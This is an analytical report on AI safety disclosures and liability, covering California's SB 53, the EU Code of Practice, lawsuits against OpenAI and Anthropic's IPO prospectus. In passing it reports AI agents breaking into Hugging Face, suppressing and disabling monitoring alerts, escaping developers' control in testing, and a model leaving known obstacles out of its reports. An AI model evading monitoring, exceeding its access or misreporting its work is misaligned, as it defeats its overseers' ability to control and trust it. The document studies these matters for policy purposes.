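Vetting probably rejects honest applicants more often when they have no institution behind them. A bank's security team can prove who employs it and what it protects, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them and no fixed network address. The same is true of many students and independent researchers, including some in countries where the developer can't check documents. Their software also has flaws, which attackers can look for without anyone's approval.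 Developers could reduce this problem by letting universities or open-source foundations vouch for individuals, or by having an approved team scan a volunteer's code and send back fixes.

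## How laws and outside reviewers use the statements

California law requires a large AI company to publish an account of a new model's dangers by the time outside customers first use it. Until 2026, system cards were mostly voluntary, and a developer could ignore its own safety framework at little legal risk. Regulators, investors and campaigners can now treat statements in these documents as promises or as evidence.

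### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table summarises the law's main duties. The text of the law is in AGORA's archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025).

| Duty | Who has it | Limits |
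|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | All these developers; large ones must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators | Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | A developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |
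| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All these developers | Exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large developers | Same exemption |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | All these developers | Narrow definition of an incident |
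| Send the state regular summaries of the risk from using models internally | Large developers | Confidential |

A system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information. The developer must publish it by the time it makes the model available to a third party for use, so the requirement applies to a public preview. A delay like Google's in publishing the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be illegal now.

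The deadline for the report does not apply to access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so outside testers can start work before anything is public. This exemption may not cover vetted partners, because a security team that uses the model to find flaws in its own software is not evaluating the model. If a court took that view, the report would be due on the first day of a vetted release, which may be weeks before the public launch.

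The ban on false statements covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A false claim about safeguards against a hacker who directs every step might therefore fall outside the ban, as would a false claim about a chatbot's answers on self-harm. Large developers are more constrained because they also may not mislead people about following their frameworks, and a framework like OpenAI's covers human hackers too.

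The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and had added the good-faith exemption and made the internal-use assessments confidential. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A fine of that size is unlikely to change a release decision, but a public finding that a company misled people about catastrophic risk might, especially if investors acted on it.

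New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. As more states, including Illinois, legislate, a single system card will have to satisfy several laws. Developers will probably write to meet the strictest one, so people in states without such a law may benefit too.

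### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. The company wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level, but was "activating the associated safeguards".

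The February 5 launch measures that Fortune (2026) described mostly addressed misuse. OpenAI released the model first to paying ChatGPT subscribers. It held back full API access, which would have let people automate the model's use at scale, and set up a vetted-access programme for security professionals.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group, argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put safeguards against misalignment in place before release, as Fortune (2026) reported on February 10. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also calls for these safeguards when a model is High in cybersecurity, in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

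OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only for models that have both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the system card.

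The Midas Project seems to have the better argument about the framework's wording. The framework requires protection against misalignment before OpenAI uses a High model at large scale internally, and this does not obviously depend on autonomy. OpenAI's factual position is also awkward, because it promotes the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks" in the same system card. Working on a long task with a person steering isn't the same as working independently, but the two are close enough that a reader would want to see test results.

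Under SB 53, a court could ask whether OpenAI followed its framework. Good faith is no defence to a failure to follow it, so the court would have to decide what the framework meant. The court could also ask whether OpenAI misled people when it wrote that it was activating the associated safeguards. An honest and reasonable reading of an ambiguous policy would protect the company against that second claim.

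If OpenAI's clarification changed what the framework required, the company should have published a revised framework with a justification. A passage in one model's system card would probably not be enough.

The dispute also shows how a precautionary classification can disadvantage a developer. OpenAI's evidence was incomplete, so it might have been able to defend keeping GPT-5.3-Codex below High. By classifying the model as High, it committed itself to a list of safeguards that anyone could check.

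On July 25, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The attack makes the February complaint look more important, because that complaint was about models acting on their own. But other models carried out the attack, and the disputed safeguards might not have stopped them.

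### OpenAI's own reports as evidence

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. His office announced a subpoena at the start of October in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and argued that developers must prevent cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. He sued on November 16, which his office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

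Bonta's two claims rest on older laws. According to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), one is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance. SB 53 would have been hard to apply to the attack itself, because most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

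The older laws also offer stronger remedies. The state is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but it also wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

Much of California's case against OpenAI comes from the company's own disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two that Bonta cites. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

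According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI had earlier told the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight. The disclosures help Bonta argue that those assurances were deceptive. Admitting that its controls failed would have carried less legal risk for a company that had promised less.

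Bonta also blames OpenAI for withholding information, complaining that it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has found, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published. No court has yet tested the allegations. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta attributes the attack to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. That will be harder to prove than a contradiction between two published statements.

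Florida's suit relies on a ban on deceptive trade practices, and the Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. According to PPC Land, the assurances Florida disputes include LinkedIn advertisements to parents about "always-on teen safety protections". Advertising is easier to challenge than a system card because it makes a flat claim that one failure can contradict, while a card usually gives a failure rate and describes the test.

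The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Senate have also opened inquiries. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices without a law written for AI, so it could pursue a misleading safety claim that influenced customers. The Senate can use its inquiry to demand documents and put further statements on the record, but not to fine a company. Anthropic's later account of its July incidents already differs from the one it gave Congress.

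### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A voluntary code gives them one way to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety and security part in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

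Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office a detailed model report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The public may see much less. Companies must publish high-level summaries when this is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In California, by contrast, the report is public but may contain little detail.

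#### Staged access

The code lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer might start with registered users of its programming interface and widen access after monitoring has gone well. This requires more than letting subscribers in first. To get credit for staged access, a developer should be able to show what it monitored and what would have stopped the next stage. OpenAI published no such standard for its GPT-5.6 preview.

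#### Models "similarly safe or safer"

A developer doesn't have to publish the summaries or get an independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that already complies with the code. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, whether a model qualifies depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks.

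In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the two smaller models similar safeguards, it has very little extra work to do on them.

This saves effort where the danger is probably lowest, but it also gives legal weight to the choice of comparison, which developers have mostly made as they liked. Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5 as riskier than previous Sonnet models, so it would have trouble qualifying as similarly safe if it were compared with one of those. It might qualify easily if it were compared with a larger Claude model that had passed a full assessment, and both comparisons would be accurate.

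Small increases in risk could also add up if each new model is compared with the one before it, a problem OpenAI tried to avoid with ChatGPT agent. The earlier model has to comply with the code, which should help, but only if the AI Office does not accept an earlier model that itself qualified by comparison.

#### The Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. 3% of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

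At least on paper, these powers make a weak model report much riskier for a developer than a weak system card is in California. Campos expected the AI Office to enforce the rules gradually and prioritize certain areas. Until it brings a case, developers won't know how close a comparison has to be.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. A company selling shares to the US public has to give investors a prospectus. If the prospectus misstates or omits a material fact, buyers can sue, generally without having to prove the company meant to deceive them.

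Far more money is at stake in a prospectus than under SB 53. If a misstatement caused the shares to fall to 10% below the offer price, buyers in the offering could in principle claim about $8 billion. Companies therefore tend to mention everything that might go wrong. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a draft in which risks took up 80 of 261 pages. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (International Business Times) reports that the public version had about 94 pages of risks.

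The table compares some of these warnings, as quoted or summarised there and in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, with Anthropic's risk report and system cards.

| Subject | Risk report and system cards | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | The risk from misalignment is low | AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
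| Model behaviour | An argument in eight claims about how likely serious harm is | Models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" |
| Safeguards | Anthropic ran contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters for eleven months | People may get around the classifiers, or the company may disable them by accident |
| Decisions to release | Tests and reasons for each model | Judgement calls that may turn out to be wrong |
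| Automated AI research | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models |

The prospectus is less informative than the system card in every row except the last, where it was more up to date, though it sounds more alarming throughout. The word "may" could describe something that happens every day or has never happened. US courts have sometimes found it misleading to present a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred, which gives a company a good reason to cite real cases. Anthropic's prospectus mentions its models' recent cybersecurity incidents and the Chinese group that misused Claude Code.

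thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger. It mentioned existential risk only briefly, he wrote, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. This is compatible with the alarming press coverage, since reporters naturally quoted the most striking lines from a very long document.

The prospectus is most useful on the commercial pressure behind releases. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. A system card can explain why a company thinks a model is safe to release, but it doesn't normally estimate how much a six-month delay would cost. Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. It also warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident might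 be too large to insure, so victims could struggle to collect what a court awarded them.

thezvi read the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. On the day of the listing, though, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident in safety. He added that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. A future plaintiff could quote this promise, but it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it, because only the company decides how long is necessary. Shareholders can't enforce it by voting either, since the founders hold 50.1% of the votes.

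### How outsiders score disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives customers grades they can compare, since few will read a 200-page safety report. The institute collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and independent experts use them to grade each company. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range.

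The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks whether developers disclose each of 100 items about how they build, test and distribute their models. The average score in December 2025 was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed many of the items, so developers may not have become less open by that much.

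Both editions came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline for judging whether the law makes companies disclose more. They don't measure how dangerous a model is, and a company can gain a few points for openness by publishing a worse test result. But counting disclosures doesn't easily show whether they are true, and a vague statement may earn the same credit as a precise one.

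Reviewers can test the reasoning in detail, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports, but they depend on what the company lets them see. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how the company selects reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews should contain. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0, so reviewers also need to check which version applied.

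### Does liability reward silence?

A company's lawyers have an obvious reason to shorten its system card if they know a plaintiff will quote it. Bonta's case shows how that can happen. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) describes a lawsuit that poses a similar problem for Anthropic. In it, a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A published finding that a model has dangerous capabilities makes it much easier to prove that the developer knew about them.

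The EU's lighter route creates a similar incentive not to disclose. If OpenAI wanted regulators to treat GPT-6.2 Astra as similarly safe to its predecessor, disclosing the jailbreak regressions would weaken its case.

But large developers can no longer safely stay silent. Under SB 53, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A report that leaves out an important result may be misleading. The law also protects employees who manage these risks if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation, so a company can't count on keeping a bad result secret. Bonta's criticism of OpenAI's lack of transparency shows that withholding information can also hurt a company in court.

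Vague wording is a bigger problem. A developer that promises to keep a failure rate below 5% can be caught breaking that promise if the rate reaches 6%, but it will rarely be caught breaking a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The duty to follow its own framework therefore makes precise promises riskier for a developer than vague ones.

Developers can also separate the promises they publicise from the legally enforceable ones. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaking the voluntary policy might not violate the law's requirement to follow a framework, but a false statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could still be illegal.

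Since SB 53 took effect, Google has made its threshold for automated AI research vaguer, while Anthropic has made its own more precise. OpenAI published the unfavourable findings about GPT-6.2 on November 17, the day after California sued it. OpenAI had probably finished most of the system card before the lawsuit, so its next few cards will be better evidence of how it reacts to being sued.

The worry about liability is strongest for information that the law doesn't clearly require. SB 53 requires developers to summarize their risk assessments, but not to compare a model with its predecessor or list its regressions. OpenAI could probably have met the requirement without disclosing that GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Yet such statements are often the most useful to someone deciding whether to trust a new model with important work.

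Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to run the old and new models through the same safety tests and publish both sets of results. A company would then gain less from choosing a flattering comparison, and reporting a regression would seem less like an admission of fault if every competitor had to publish its own results. Legislators could also limit the penalties for faults that a company promptly reports, as US aviation regulators do in a similar way for pilots who report unintentional mistakes. This protection should not cover a company that had already told the public the opposite, because it would then excuse the kind of deception that Bonta alleges.
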